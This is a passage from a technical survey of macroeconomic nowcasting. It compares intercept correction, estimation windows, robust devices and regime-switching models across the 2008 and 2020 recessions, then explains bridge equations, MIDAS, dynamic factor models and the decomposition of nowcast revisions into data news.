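Measurement error complicates this further. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, in *Nowcasting is not just Contemporaneous Forecasting*, call a measurement error and a location shift "observationally equivalent with one data point", but the two require opposite corrections to the next forecast. Suppose output normally grows by 0.5% a quarter and the statistical office reports a fall of 1.5%, 2 points below normal. If average growth has really dropped that far, the forecaster should lower the next forecast by 2 points, to −1.5%. But if output grew normally and the office's figure for its level is 2% too low, the forecaster should raise the next forecast by 2 points, because measured growth will be about +2.5% if the next figure is right and the office has not yet revised the earlier one. A real fall followed by a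 full rebound would produce the same growth rates.

The conflict also affects how much past data to use. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry show that if a series has a fixed true value and random measurement errors, the best forecast is the average of the whole sample. If there are no measurement errors but the true value occasionally shifts, the best forecast is the latest value, and earlier data don't help. Real series have both measurement errors and shifts, so any rule for how much past data to use is a compromise.

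They think a forecaster can usually tell a measurement error from a location shift after about two periods. A measurement error does not carry over into the next period's figure, and the statistical office will probably revise the wrong figure. After a location shift, an unadjusted model misses again in the same direction. The two often occur together. Druba, Castle and Hendry observe in *Explaining nowcast errors* that early estimates are especially unreliable in periods of structural change. In July 2009, during the financial crisis, the ONS warned that its estimates were even less reliable than normal because its own models had "broken down".

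The pandemic also disrupted the surveys behind the official data. The US household survey for March 2020 covered the week of the 12th, when the shutdowns were just starting. It showed unemployment at 4.4%, and a month later the rate was 14.8%. Consumer spending, which is measured over the whole month, had already fallen 6.6% in March. As Stock and Watson note, employment therefore seems to lag behind spending in the monthly data, although weekly and daily records show that the two collapsed together in the second half of March. These problems blurred the size and timing of the downturn, though a fall of 30% was too large to attribute to measurement error.

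### Was 2020 a structural break?

Stock and Watson argue that, for the US economy as a whole, the virus did not change the basic behaviour behind business cycles. Consumers still smoothed their spending when incomes moved, and it still took time to make and ship products or to find a job. Their smoothed estimate of trend GDP growth is 2.42% a year for the end of 2019 and 2.51% after the pandemic. They also tested whether 128 monthly series moved differently with the business cycle in March 2023 to September 2024 than before the pandemic. Five series showed a change at the 5% significance level, and about six would be expected to do so by chance alone.

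Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The test has only 19 months of post-pandemic data, so, as the two economists say, it has little power to detect a change. The trend estimate is a weighted average in which each quarter counts 5% less than the one after it, so well over a third of the weight is still on data from before 2020. Those older data would hide part of any change, but they cannot explain the whole result, because a trend of 2.51% implies average growth of roughly 2.6% since the end of 2019.

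In a published comment on Stock and Watson, Lucrezia Reichlin offers a test that is more directly relevant to nowcasting. She tracks the errors of a US nowcasting model that takes in new data as they appear but keeps its pre-pandemic coefficients. Its RMSFE over the latest four quarters rose sharply in 2020, fell rapidly by the end of 2021 and was back at its old level by the end of 2023. If average growth had shifted permanently, the unadjusted model should have kept making errors of the same sign. The incoming monthly data would have corrected some of these errors, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

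Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, considers whether the extreme figures from the COVID-19 downturn were outliers, unusually large economic shocks of a familiar kind, or the result of a new kind of shock. She prefers the last explanation and treats COVID as a large and persistent health event with economic consequences. In her model, each series depends on a few common economic movements, as before, plus a virus term that is zero until March 2020. She measures the virus with hospital admissions, positive tests and deaths. Once she controls for it, the economy's responses to ordinary shocks look much as they did before 2020, while its responses to the COVID shock are much larger and die out sooner.

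Stock and Watson reach a similar conclusion using only economic data. The conference draft of Stock and Watson (2025) credits the approach to unpublished 2021 work by Maroz, Stock and Watson. Stock and Watson estimate three common movements from the years before the pandemic and test how much these explain afterwards. The three fit total employment and consumption well, but they predict far too small a fall in services and too large a fall in goods, because in an ordinary recession people postpone buying cars and furniture but keep eating out. Adding a single COVID movement removes most of these errors. This movement accounts for more than 60% of the differences across series in a given month from March to July 2020, and for almost none by 2023.

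The COVID shock they extract this way closely follows the waves of deaths, even though their data include no health statistics. Its response to each death weakened by a factor of about six between the first eight months and the fourth eight-month period, which they attribute to masks and other precautions, fatigue and eventually vaccines. The match with deaths is the best evidence for a new kind of shock, since an ordinary recession would not be expected to follow an epidemic. It also explains why past recessions were so little help in predicting how long the slump would last, which depended on the virus and on how people and governments responded to it.

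The case for a lasting break is stronger in some individual series. Stock and Watson point to remote work, early retirement and above all government debt, which rose by 17.4 percentage points between the first and third quarters of 2020, to 124% of GDP. In Reichlin's data, the share of retail sales made online jumped in early 2020 and settled at a higher level. US labour productivity did the same, while euro area productivity rose and then fell back.

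GDP did not return to its old trend in the euro area, and even the US recovery was not due only to the virus receding. Stock and Watson estimate that the COVID shock alone would have left US output somewhat below its previous path, and that the stimulus programmes of early 2021 raised consumption by about 5% by the end of 2022. They describe their method of isolating the stimulus as approximate, and Reichlin doubts that it supports a causal interpretation.

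These findings are compatible because the same event can be a break for one series and model but not for another. Clements and Hendry argue that whether a structural break occurs depends as much on the model as on the economy. The pandemic was a one-off shock for a model of US GDP growth with a constant average, but a location shift for a model of online retail sales. It was also a location shift for a model in which euro-area output returns to its pre-2020 trend. Such a model would have kept forecasting a catch-up that did not happen.

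## Methods for forecasting after a break, and the V-shaped test

After a location shift, most models keep predicting a return to the old average. Forecasters have several ways to correct this, nearly all of which give more weight to the latest figures. This works when a shock lasts, but in a V-shaped recession the next growth rate is close to the opposite of the latest one.

### Correcting a model by its last error

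Intercept correction is the simplest remedy and has a long history in economic forecasting. The forecaster works out how far the model missed last quarter and adds some or all of that error to the next forecast:

corrected forecast = ŷₜ + c(yₜ₋₁ − ŷₜ₋₁)

Applying this correction to the constant-growth forecast gives the earlier family of rules, with c in place of φ, so a full correction (c = 1) gives the no-change forecast. Correcting in full means assuming that whatever caused the last error will cause an equal one next quarter.

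A full correction also carries last quarter's noise into the next forecast, so adding only part of the error can work better. If average growth has shifted by s for good and the quarterly noise has variance σ², the corrected constant-growth forecast has

MSFE = (1 − c)²s² + (1 + c²)σ²

which is lowest at c = s²/(s² + σ²). With σ at 1.5 points, as in the 2010s, the best c is 0.5 for a shift of 1.5 points and 0.8 for a shift of 3 points. For the error of −33.7 points in the second quarter of 2020, it is 0.998. An error that large cannot be ordinary noise, so the formula recommends correcting nearly all of it. But the formula takes a permanent shift for granted.

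Differencing reaches the same forecast by another route. The forecaster estimates the model as usual but then uses it to predict only the change in growth since last quarter. For the AR(2) this gives

ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + α₁(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) + α₂(yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃)

The constant α₀ has dropped out, and with it the average that the model would return to. With the illustrative coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1, the forecast for the third quarter of 2020 is

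−31.4 + 0.3 × (−26.4) + 0.1 × (−7.1) = −40.0

Intercept correction also gives −40.0, the sum of the AR(2)'s own forecast of −8.5 and its second-quarter error of −31.5. This is worse than the no-change forecast because the model already projects part of the slump forward, and the correction adds the second-quarter error on top.

A more aggressive version, double differencing, adds the latest change in growth to the latest growth rate. It assumes growth will keep falling (or rising) by as much as it just did.

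Both remedies have smoothed versions that react less to a single figure. A forecaster can add the average of the last four errors to the forecast instead of the latest error. The smoothed differenced forecast starts from average growth over the last few quarters, then adds a fraction of the gap between the latest growth rate and average growth in the quarters before it. Smoothing reduces the noise but delays the adjustment, so it suits shocks that last longer than the averaging period. If the averages cover the whole sample, the forecast is almost the same as the original model's.

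### Using less of the past

A forecaster can also leave the model alone and estimate it on recent data only. The obvious choice is to discard everything from before the break, but Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake. Older data bias the forecast towards the old average, but they also make the estimate less noisy. For a model with only a constant, the trade-off is

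MSFE = σ² + (v₁/v)²s² + σ²/v

where v₁ is the number of quarters from before the break, v is the total number used and s is the size of the shift. Suppose σ is 1.5 points and four quarters have passed since the break. After a shift of 1 point, the best window includes two quarters from before it. After a shift of 3 points, it includes none. Older data are also more useful if the series was less noisy before the break.

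Forecasters rarely know the date or size of a break, so Pesaran and Timmermann suggest comparing how estimation windows of different lengths perform on recent data, or averaging the forecasts from many windows. They also recommend at least two or three observations per estimated coefficient, so an AR(2) would need six to nine quarters of data. Their analysis assumes that no new break occurs in the quarter being forecast. This assumption fails immediately in a V-shaped recession.

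Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared several ways of discounting old data. A rolling window keeps a fixed number of recent observations. Exponential weighting keeps them all but gives each one a fraction less weight than the one after it:

ŷₜ = λ[yₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)yₜ₋₂ + (1 − λ)²yₜ₋₃ + …]

The larger λ is, the faster the rule discounts older data. They also averaged forecasts over all possible windows ending in the latest period, and tried a monitoring rule that tests for a break every period and gradually moves to post-break data once it finds one.

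In one simulation, the mean of the series jumps from 0 to 1.6 and stays there. Compared with an autoregression estimated on all the data, a 20-period rolling window lowered the RMSFE by 32%, averaging over windows by 21% and monitoring by at most 9%. When the mean did not change, the rolling window raised the RMSFE by 9% and fast exponential weighting by 25%, while averaging over windows raised it by only 1%. No method was best in every case, but averaging over windows offered the best balance between accuracy after a break and accuracy without one.

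These simulations provide little evidence about V-shaped recessions, because Eklund and colleagues define structural change as permanent. Standard break tests also exclude the last 5–15% of the sample, so they cannot detect a very recent break. The monitoring rule can detect one, but it switches to the post-break model only five periods after detection. In quarterly data, that delay is more than a year, much longer than the two-month recession of 2020.

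Regime-switching models are the only method here with an explicit estimate of how long a slump lasts. They divide history into states, such as expansion and recession, each with its own average growth, and estimate the probability of moving between them. Suppose growth averages +3% in expansions and −3% in recessions, and a recession has a 75% chance of continuing into the next quarter. Recessions then last four quarters on average, and the forecast made during one is

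0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × 3 = −1.5

The weakness is that the model learns these numbers from past recessions, so it can only predict kinds of change that have happened before.

### The British test of 2008–11

Castle, Clements and Hendry tested several of these methods on British GDP in the financial crisis. They estimated each model on data from 1958 to the end of 2007, then made 14 one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 2008 Q1 to 2011 Q2. The models included autoregressions with up to eight lags and vector autoregressions. The vector autoregressions, which predict growth, inflation and the interest rate from past values of all three, had one forecast fewer. They compared both types, with and without corrections, against simpler methods and the average of all twelve methods.

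| Method | Annual growth: bias | Annual growth: RMSFE | Quarterly growth: bias | Quarterly growth: RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −1.13 | 1.65 | −1.52 | 3.18 |
| The same, intercept-corrected | −0.10 | 0.98 | −0.66 | 2.20 |
| Vector autoregression | −1.21 | 2.04 | −1.50 | 3.31 |
| The same, differenced | −0.02 | 1.14 | −0.75 | 2.17 |
| No change in growth | −0.11 | 1.61 | −0.65 | 2.25 |
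| Double differencing | −0.03 | 1.16 | −0.65 | 2.51 |
| Smoothed differencing, four quarters | −0.09 | 1.80 | −0.68 | 2.30 |
| Smoothed differencing, two quarters | −0.06 | 1.35 | −0.64 | 2.20 |
| Average of all twelve methods | −0.44 | 1.16 | −1.00 | 2.57 |

*Forecasts of UK GDP growth, 2008 Q1 to 2011 Q2, in percentage points. A negative bias means that forecasts were too high. The quarterly figures are large enough that they are probably at annual rates.*

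The uncorrected models kept predicting a return to normal growth, so their forecasts were more than a percentage point too high on average. Correcting the autoregression lowered its RMSFE by 40% for annual growth and 31% for quarterly growth. The vector autoregression was among the worst methods, but its differenced version, which uses the same estimated coefficients, was among the best.

The test favoured the robust devices in two ways. First, British output fell by about 6% in 2008–09 but by no more than 2.1% in any quarter, so the slump must have lasted at least three quarters, and the error in one quarter was a reasonable guide to the error in the next. Second, annual growth compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so even a one-quarter fall depresses it for four quarters. The improvement for quarterly growth is therefore better evidence than the improvement for annual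 growth, though it comes from only one recession. The economists also used a single data vintage, from July 2011, so their corrections started from figures that had already been revised.

They repeated the exercise for the British unemployment rate, with annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecasts for 2009 to 2014. Here intercept correction made the forecasts less accurate, raising the RMSFE of the vector autoregression from 0.90 to 1.10 points and that of a model with a long-run equilibrium from 1.08 to 1.37. Unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and the uncorrected models predicted it well from the gap between the real interest rate and economic growth. Both had fallen, so the gap moved much less than growth did. With no location shift to fix, the corrections only added noise. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, robust devices forecast more accurately.

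### The American test of 2020

The fall in US GDP growth reversed in the third quarter of 2020. The constant-growth rule forecast growth of 2.3% for that quarter. Its second-quarter error, measured against the third estimate, was −33.7 points. Adding that error to the third-quarter forecast gives −31.4%, whereas the advance estimate was +33.1%.

The table applies the same third estimates to the other methods. For simplicity, it assumes growth was 2.3% before the second half of 2019. The last column shows the errors if growth had instead stayed at −31.4%.

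| Method | Forecast | Actual error | Error if the collapse had repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth, no correction | +2.3 | +30.8 | −33.7 |
| One quarter of the last error added | −6.1 | +39.2 | −25.3 |
| Half of the last error added | −14.6 | +47.7 | −16.9 |
| Full intercept correction | −31.4 | +64.5 | 0.0 |
| Double differencing | −57.8 | +90.9 | +26.4 |
| Average of the last four errors added | −8.1 | +41.2 | −23.3 |
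| Exponential weights, λ = 0.3 | −9.4 | +42.5 | −22.0 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.05 | +0.3 | +32.8 | −31.7 |
| Average over all windows since mid-2009 | −1.6 | +34.7 | −29.8 |
| Regime-switching example | −1.5 | +34.6 | −29.9 |

*Worked forecasts of annualised US growth in 2020 Q3, %, with errors in percentage points.*

Every correction made the forecast worse, and larger corrections made it worse by more. Adding half of the last error instead of all of it reduced the miss from 64.5 to 47.7 points, and adding a quarter reduced it to 39.2. Over the four quarters of 2020, adding half of the error gave an RMSFE of 29.6 points, between 23.7 for constant growth and 38.2 for the no-change forecast.

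The two error columns always differ by 64.5 points, the gap between the two possible outcomes. A weaker correction therefore reduces the error in a rebound by as many points as it increases the error in a repeat of the collapse, and no choice of window or weight can reduce both.

Waiting for a clearer pattern in the errors would not have helped much either. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry propose treating a run of increasingly large errors of the same sign as a signal that the trend has suddenly changed. The constant-growth forecast had errors of −7.1 points in the first quarter of 2020 and −35.2 in the second. A forecaster who acted on those two errors would have declared a new downward trend just before the rebound. The third error was +30.8, so a forecaster who waited for it would have seen the run end and found no new trend.

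### Borrowing the errors of the financial crisis

A forecaster can use the errors a model made in an earlier crisis instead of its latest error. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, did this for the G7 countries. For the US, they predicted quarterly GDP growth from one monthly series at a time, using eleven variants of the same kind of regression. They also used an autoregression on GDP alone. The six monthly series were industrial production, employment, a survey of purchasing managers, a credit spread, expected stock-market volatility and an index of financial conditions.

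Their reconstruction uses GDP from 1960 to the end of 2019 and monthly data up to March 2020, as a forecaster would have had them just before the advance estimate of first-quarter GDP. They ran the same models from the equivalent point in 2008, with GDP up to the second quarter and monthly data up to September. They then added each model's errors from 2008–11, quarter by quarter, to its forecasts for 2020 onwards. This correction assumes that the new crisis and its recovery will unfold like the old ones.

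| Monthly series | Uncorrected | With 2008–11 errors added | Models estimated on 2008–11 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
| Employment | +2.0 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Credit spread | −0.4 | −2.9 | +1.2 |
| Stock-market volatility | −0.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Purchasing managers | +2.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Financial conditions | +3.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

*Average nowcasts of annualised US growth in 2020 Q1 by Foroni and colleagues, %. The advance estimate was −4.8%.*

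The correction lowered the average absolute error across the six series from 5.6 to 3.2 points. With industrial production, it moved the forecasts in the wrong direction, because several of those models had underpredicted growth in the third quarter of 2008. The last column shows a different remedy, re-estimating the models on crisis data alone. This worked very well with industrial production, but it uses only 15 quarters of data and the results vary widely.

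The borrowed errors were a poor guide to the recovery. With industrial production or employment as the monthly series, the corrected forecasts showed output still below its pre-pandemic level at the end of 2022, but it regained that level in the first half of 2021. Most of the uncorrected forecasts based on industrial production showed it returning to that level during 2021, although they had badly underestimated the collapse. The median corrected forecast for growth in 2021 was 2.1%. In the current data, output in 2020 averaged 3.3% below its level at the end of 2019, so growth in 2021 would have been 3.4% if output had averaged its end-2019 level that year.

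Foroni and colleagues also note that the correction made the forecasts much more alike. A single common pattern accounted for 65% of the variation in the GDP and investment forecasts before correction and more than 94% after it. The forecasts became more alike because the correction gave them all the shape of the same earlier crisis, so their agreement was not evidence that they were accurate.

They applied the same method to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey by the Philadelphia Fed. At the end of the first quarter, its median forecasts for the four quarters of 2020 were all around +2%. The corrected forecasts were −1.7%, −7.4%, −4.1% and −0.6%. Measured against the advance estimates, the correction made the forecasts more accurate in the first two quarters and less accurate in the last two. The RMSFE fell slightly, from 23.6 to 22.7 points, because the gain from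 capturing a small part of the collapse outweighed the larger errors in the recovery.

### Forecasting the break itself

All these methods respond to a break after it has happened. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, ask what it would take to predict one. They list six necessary conditions:

1. The break is predictable, meaning that its causes come before it.
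2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. The forecaster has that information in time.
4. The forecasting model includes it.
5. There is a workable way to choose the right model.
6. The resulting forecasts are accurate enough to be useful.

Their main example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. An undersea earthquake caused it, so the wave was predictable in principle once the earthquake had struck. But the Indian Ocean had no warning system at the time, so the forecast failed on the third condition. The Pacific did have a warning system, and forecasters there could already predict when and where a tsunami would reach land.

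In economics the missing information often comes from outside the usual data. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry therefore separate the regular forces in an economic model, such as prices and incomes, from the drivers of breaks, which may lie in law, politics, technology or war. For instance, British demand for money depended on prices, incomes and interest rates until a 1984 law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. People then wanted to hold more money at the same prices and incomes. A forecaster who followed only the economic series would have seen the effects of the law without knowing what caused them.

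Lockdowns were a driver of this second kind. No forecaster had usable information about them before 2020. According to *Covid19 pandemic and macroeconomic forecasting* (2021), the probability ranges that Hantzsche and Young published for British growth in November 2019 assigned negligible probability to the 2020 outcome. Wenham, Hendry and colleagues write in *Forecasting Challenges* that earlier forecasts could not have included lockdowns because the decisions had no precedent.

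By the last week of March 2020 the first three conditions were largely met for the second quarter. Governments had announced the closures, anyone could read the orders, and most of the lost output was still to come. Nobody knew how long the closures would last.

The fourth and fifth conditions were not met. Standard models had no variable for lockdowns, and forecasters had no earlier lockdown from which to estimate its effect. They could still make rough calculations by hand. If the closures removed 5% of output for the quarter, growth would be −19% at an annual rate, while a loss of 10% would give −34% and a loss of 15% would give −48%. Any of these forecasts is far better than +2.3%, but the range is too wide to fully meet the sixth condition. Forecasters could tell the direction and approximate date of the break from the announcements, but they needed other data to estimate its size. Weekly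 series soon gave the first indications.

The announcements also contained a hint about the rebound. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2022), in *Covid-19 & implications for macro forecasting*, describe a chain in which rising cases lead to a lockdown, output falls, cases then fall and the government relaxes the lockdown. A forecaster who accepted this chain had reason to expect part of the fall in output to reverse. By July the public also knew about the partial reopening. Neither the chain nor the reopening settled how much output would return, or whether a second wave would interrupt the recovery.

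People also act on forecasts. If a government takes a predicted break seriously and prevents it, the forecast will look wrong. This happened to a model of British unemployment in 2020.

### How robust devices did in the pandemic

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*, defend robust devices with evidence from the pandemic. Their device averages three simple forecasts from a series' own past, with trends damped to prevent extreme extrapolation. They compared it with an economic model in which unemployment rises when hiring becomes unprofitable, with profitability measured by the gap between the real interest rate and growth.

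The economic model, estimated on data to the end of 2019, predicted a steep rise in unemployment in the spring of 2020 because output had collapsed. The rise did not come, since the government's furlough scheme was paying 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. From March to September, the average error of forecasts made three months ahead was 0.81 percentage points for the economic model and 0.37 for the robust device. In 2019, when nothing unusual happened, the economic model was more accurate, with an average error of 0.08 points compared with 0.11.

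The robust device succeeded here, but the series was not V-shaped. Measured unemployment barely moved in the spring, so the device, which extrapolates the recent past, correctly predicted little change. The economic model failed because it predicted a break that policy prevented. When unemployment began to rise in the summer, the device missed the rise, and its three-month-ahead errors grew to about 0.8 points.

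Profitability, an input to the economic model in the same experiment, depends on output growth and did collapse and rebound. In one version, Castle, Doornik and Hendry forecast it with the robust device, which missed the plunge in March and April. In May and June, the device predicted very large negative values and missed the rebound, just as the no-change forecast did for US GDP. With this input, the three-month-ahead unemployment forecast for July was off by 1.72 points, compared with 0.64 when the model used actual profitability.

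They also tried a variable for the lockdown and accompanying policies. With data only up to March, the estimate of its effect was too imprecise to help much. With one more month of data, the estimated effect was about three times as large and highly significant, and the average error of the next three forecasts fell from 0.67 to 0.18 points. A new variable can therefore help a model adjust quickly to a break, but only after some of the break's effects have appeared in the data.

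Robust forecasting devices did better on the epidemic itself. In early March 2020 their seven-day forecasts of total deaths in Italy were far too low, but one more day of data brought them close to the actual path. The change in the epidemic's growth lasted for weeks, and the forecasts took only a day to adapt. Daily forecasts can adapt to a two-month shock in time to be useful, but the first quarterly GDP figure to show the full collapse came out when the rebound was already under way.

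## How monthly indicators enter a nowcast

Monthly statistics on the second quarter of 2020 began to appear in mid-April, three and a half months before the first GDP figure. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) lists the usual publication delays for the main US series, based on the January 2011 releases. The table applies these delays to April 2020, so most of the dates are approximate.

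| Series | Usual delay after the month ends | Figure for April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed survey of manufacturers | −10 days | mid-April |
| Consumer confidence survey | −5 days | late April |
| National survey of purchasing managers | 3 days | start of May |
| Employment and unemployment | 7 days | early May |
| Retail sales, industrial production | 14 days | mid-May |
| Housing starts | 19 days | second half of May |
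| Household income and consumer spending | 29 days | end of May |
| Exports and imports | 43 days | June |
| GDP, second quarter | 28 days after the quarter ends | 30 July |

*A negative delay means that the figure appears before the month is over.*

The April employment report came out nearly twelve weeks before the second-quarter GDP figure. By mid-July, forecasters had data on employment, retail sales and industrial production for all three months of the quarter.

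Before then, the data were always incomplete, and some series ended earlier than others. On 10 May 2020, the employment figures ran to April, retail sales and industrial production to March, and GDP only to the first quarter. Economists call this uneven end the "ragged edge". Hopp (2022), in *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting*, lists it as one of three problems that any nowcasting method must solve. The other two are that GDP is quarterly while most indicators are monthly, and that there can be more indicators than the available history can support.

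### From monthly growth to quarterly growth

Because quarterly growth compares three-month averages, growth in the second quarter is roughly the average of three comparisons: April with January, May with February, and June with March. Growth from January to April is the sum of monthly growth in February, March and April, and the other two comparisons break down in the same way. April's growth appears in all three sums, March's and May's in two, and February's and June's in one. This gives

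y = (m_Feb + 2m_Mar + 3m_Apr + 2m_May + m_Jun) / 9

where y is quarterly growth and m is monthly growth, both at annual rates. If the monthly and quarterly rates are plain percentage changes, the divisor is 3 instead of 9.

The formula is an approximation, but the error is small even for large movements. The formula also shows why the first-quarter figure for 2020 looked so mild. March is the last month of the first quarter, so its growth has a weight of 1/9 in that quarter's figure and 2/9 in the second quarter's.

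Suppose that daily output is steady at 100 until the middle of March, then drops to 88 and stays there. Output averages 94 in March and 88 in April, so it falls by about 6% in each month. It averages 98 in the first quarter, 2% below the previous quarter, and 88 in the second, a further fall of 10.2%. At annual rates, these are falls of 7.8% and 35.0%. The single drop in March thus produces a modest quarterly decline followed by a much larger one, similar to the official figures of −5.0% and −31.4%.

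Growth late in a quarter also carries over into the next one. If output in this example recovers to 92 in May and 96 in June, the second quarter averages 92. If output then stays at 96 through September, third-quarter growth is 4.3%, or 18.6% at an annual rate, even though output does not grow in any month of that quarter. A forecaster who has only quarterly GDP sees two falls in a row and cannot detect this carryover.

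### Four methods and the months not yet published

The oldest method, the bridge equation, is an ordinary regression of quarterly GDP growth on a monthly indicator that the forecaster has converted to quarterly growth:

yₜ = α + βxₜ + eₜ

A forecaster who uses retail sales to nowcast second-quarter GDP in mid-May has the April figure but not those for May and June. The forecaster first predicts the two missing months, usually with an autoregression on past retail sales, then calculates quarterly growth in sales and puts it into the equation. With several indicators, the forecaster can include them all in one regression or average the nowcasts from separate ones. Central banks also use bridge equations for each component of GDP and add up the results.

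A forecaster who fills in the missing months faces the problem of the previous two sections again, on a smaller scale. In the example above, if an indicator showed April's output exactly and the forecaster assumed that output would stay at 88 in May and June, the nowcast would be −35.0% at an annual rate. The correct figure on the path that recovers to 96 is −22.3%. Even with perfect data for April, the nowcast would be off by almost 13 percentage points, because the forecaster has to judge whether the fall will last.

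Mixed-data sampling, or MIDAS, avoids filling in the months. The regression uses the monthly figures directly and estimates how much weight each should have:

yₜ = α + β(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M) + eₜ

Here x₁ is the latest published month, x₂ the month before it, and so on. Estimating every weight separately would take too much data, so a common version generates them all from two parameters:

wₘ = exp(θ₁m + θ₂m²) / Σ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²), summing over j from 1 to M

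With three months, θ₁ = −0.5 and θ₂ = 0, the weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The equation leaves out unpublished months. The drawback is that the forecaster needs a separate equation for each stage of the quarter, because the latest published month is April in mid-May and May in mid-June. Each equation can also include only a few indicators, so forecasters who have many usually average the results of several equations.

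A dynamic factor model uses many series at once by assuming that a few unobserved common movements, or factors, drive them all. With one factor, the model for series i in month t is

xᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

fₜ = ρfₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where μᵢ is the average of the series, λᵢ measures how strongly it moves with the factor f, and eᵢₜ is movement peculiar to that series. GDP can be one of the series, with a monthly growth rate that nobody observes and a quarterly rate that follows from the 1–2–3–2–1 formula.

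The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating something unobserved from noisy data, estimates the factor month by month. It predicts the factor from its past and each series from the factor, then corrects its estimate of the factor using the available figures. If April retail sales are missing, it uses only the surveys and employment for the correction. For May and June, when all the series are missing, it predicts the factor from its past alone. A common procedure is to estimate the coefficients on the months with complete data, then run the filter on the whole data set, including months with missing figures.

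The Federal Reserve Board began a project to nowcast GDP with a factor model in 2003, and many central banks have since built their own. The New York Fed's model, which Almuzara and colleagues describe, has one factor that affects every series and others for surveys, the labour market, and prices and other series in current dollars. Another factor is active only from March to September 2020.

In a mixed-frequency vector autoregression, every variable depends on the past values of all the others:

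zₜ = c + A₁zₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚzₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

The list z contains the monthly indicators and monthly GDP growth. In *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (Huber, Koop and colleagues, 2020), the model treats monthly GDP growth as unobserved and ties it to the published quarterly figure every third month, again with the 1–2–3–2–1 weights. In the linear version, the Kalman filter estimates the missing monthly values, as in a factor model. Another version works at quarterly frequency and splits each indicator into three series, one for each month of the quarter.

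A vector autoregression with five monthly lags has 180 lag coefficients if it includes six variables and 2,000 if it includes 20. According to Hopp, the number of coefficients usually limits standard vector autoregressions to fewer than ten variables. Forecasters who want to include more variables use Bayesian methods, which pull the coefficients towards simple starting values unless the data strongly support other values.

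The choice of method made some difference in ordinary times. Bańbura and colleagues tested a factor model with 24 US series on the data vintages available from 1995 to 2010. It was more accurate than the average of 23 bridge equations and about as accurate as the Survey of Professional Forecasters in the middle of the quarter. They also conclude from a review of the literature that GDP forecasts clearly beat constant growth only for the current quarter and the one just ended. Forecasters' ability to predict growth thus seems to come mostly from data on a quarter that has already begun.

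### News and weights

Once a model predicts every series, it can also explain why its nowcast changes. Let ŷ_old be the nowcast before a release, x the published figure and x̂ the model's prediction of that figure. The difference between the two is the news:

v = x − x̂

The old nowcast already uses all the information behind x̂, so only v can improve it. The best revision is the multiple of v that comes closest to the old nowcast's error, y − ŷ_old. Choosing the multiple w to minimise the expected value of (y − ŷ_old − wv)² gives

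w = Cov(y − ŷ_old, v) / Var(v)

and therefore

ŷ_new − ŷ_old = wv

When several figures arrive together, the revision is the sum over all of them:

ŷ_new − ŷ_old = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

If all the monthly figures match the model's predictions, the nowcast does not change, however good or bad the figures are. When some figures differ from the predictions, the model has to weight these surprises jointly, because two of them may reflect the same event.

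An invented example shows what determines the weights. Suppose that quarterly growth is 2 + f, where f is a common factor with an expected value of zero and a variance of 4. The forecaster has a business survey and an employment figure, both in units where one point corresponds to one point of GDP growth. Each equals f plus noise. The noise has a variance of 4 in the survey and 1 in employment. For one release, the weight is then

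w = P / (P + σ²)

where P is the remaining variance of f and σ² is the variance of the noise.

The survey comes out first, 3 points below the model's prediction. Its weight is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, so the nowcast falls by 1.5 points, from 2.0% to 0.5%. The model's prediction for employment also falls by 1.5 points, and P drops from 4 to 2. Employment then comes in 3 points below the original prediction. Only 1.5 points of that shortfall are news, with a weight of 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67, so the nowcast falls by another point, to −0.5%.

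| Order of release | Change due to survey | Change due to employment | Final nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey first | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5% |
| Employment first | −0.1 | −2.4 | −0.5% |
| Both together | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5% |

*Invented example, changes in percentage points.*

The final nowcast is the same in every case, but the survey has fifteen times the effect when it comes first. A series' weight therefore depends on its timing as well as its quality. A weak figure can also raise the nowcast if it is better than the updated prediction. Had employment been only 1 point below the original prediction, it would have been half a point above the updated one, and the nowcast would have risen by a third of a point.

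The New York Fed publishes this breakdown every week. On 7 July 2023, for instance, it lowered its nowcast by 0.6 points because of disappointing news from manufacturing surveys and international trade.

The rule requires a model that predicts the indicators and GDP jointly. Bridge equations and MIDAS do not, so they provide no consistent measure of news. The rule also assumes that old data and the model's coefficients stay the same. In the reconstruction by Almuzara and colleagues, revisions to earlier data accounted for 9% of the nowcast's movements in 2017–19, and changes in the model's parameters for another 6%. The accuracy of the weights also depends on the model's estimates of P and σ², which some newer models allow to change over time.

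### Earlier, more frequent and broader information

When a nowcast that uses monthly data beats a benchmark built from past GDP, the gain combines three advantages, each of which can occur without the others. Monthly data arrive sooner, show what happened within the quarter, and cover parts of the economy that may behave differently from the total.

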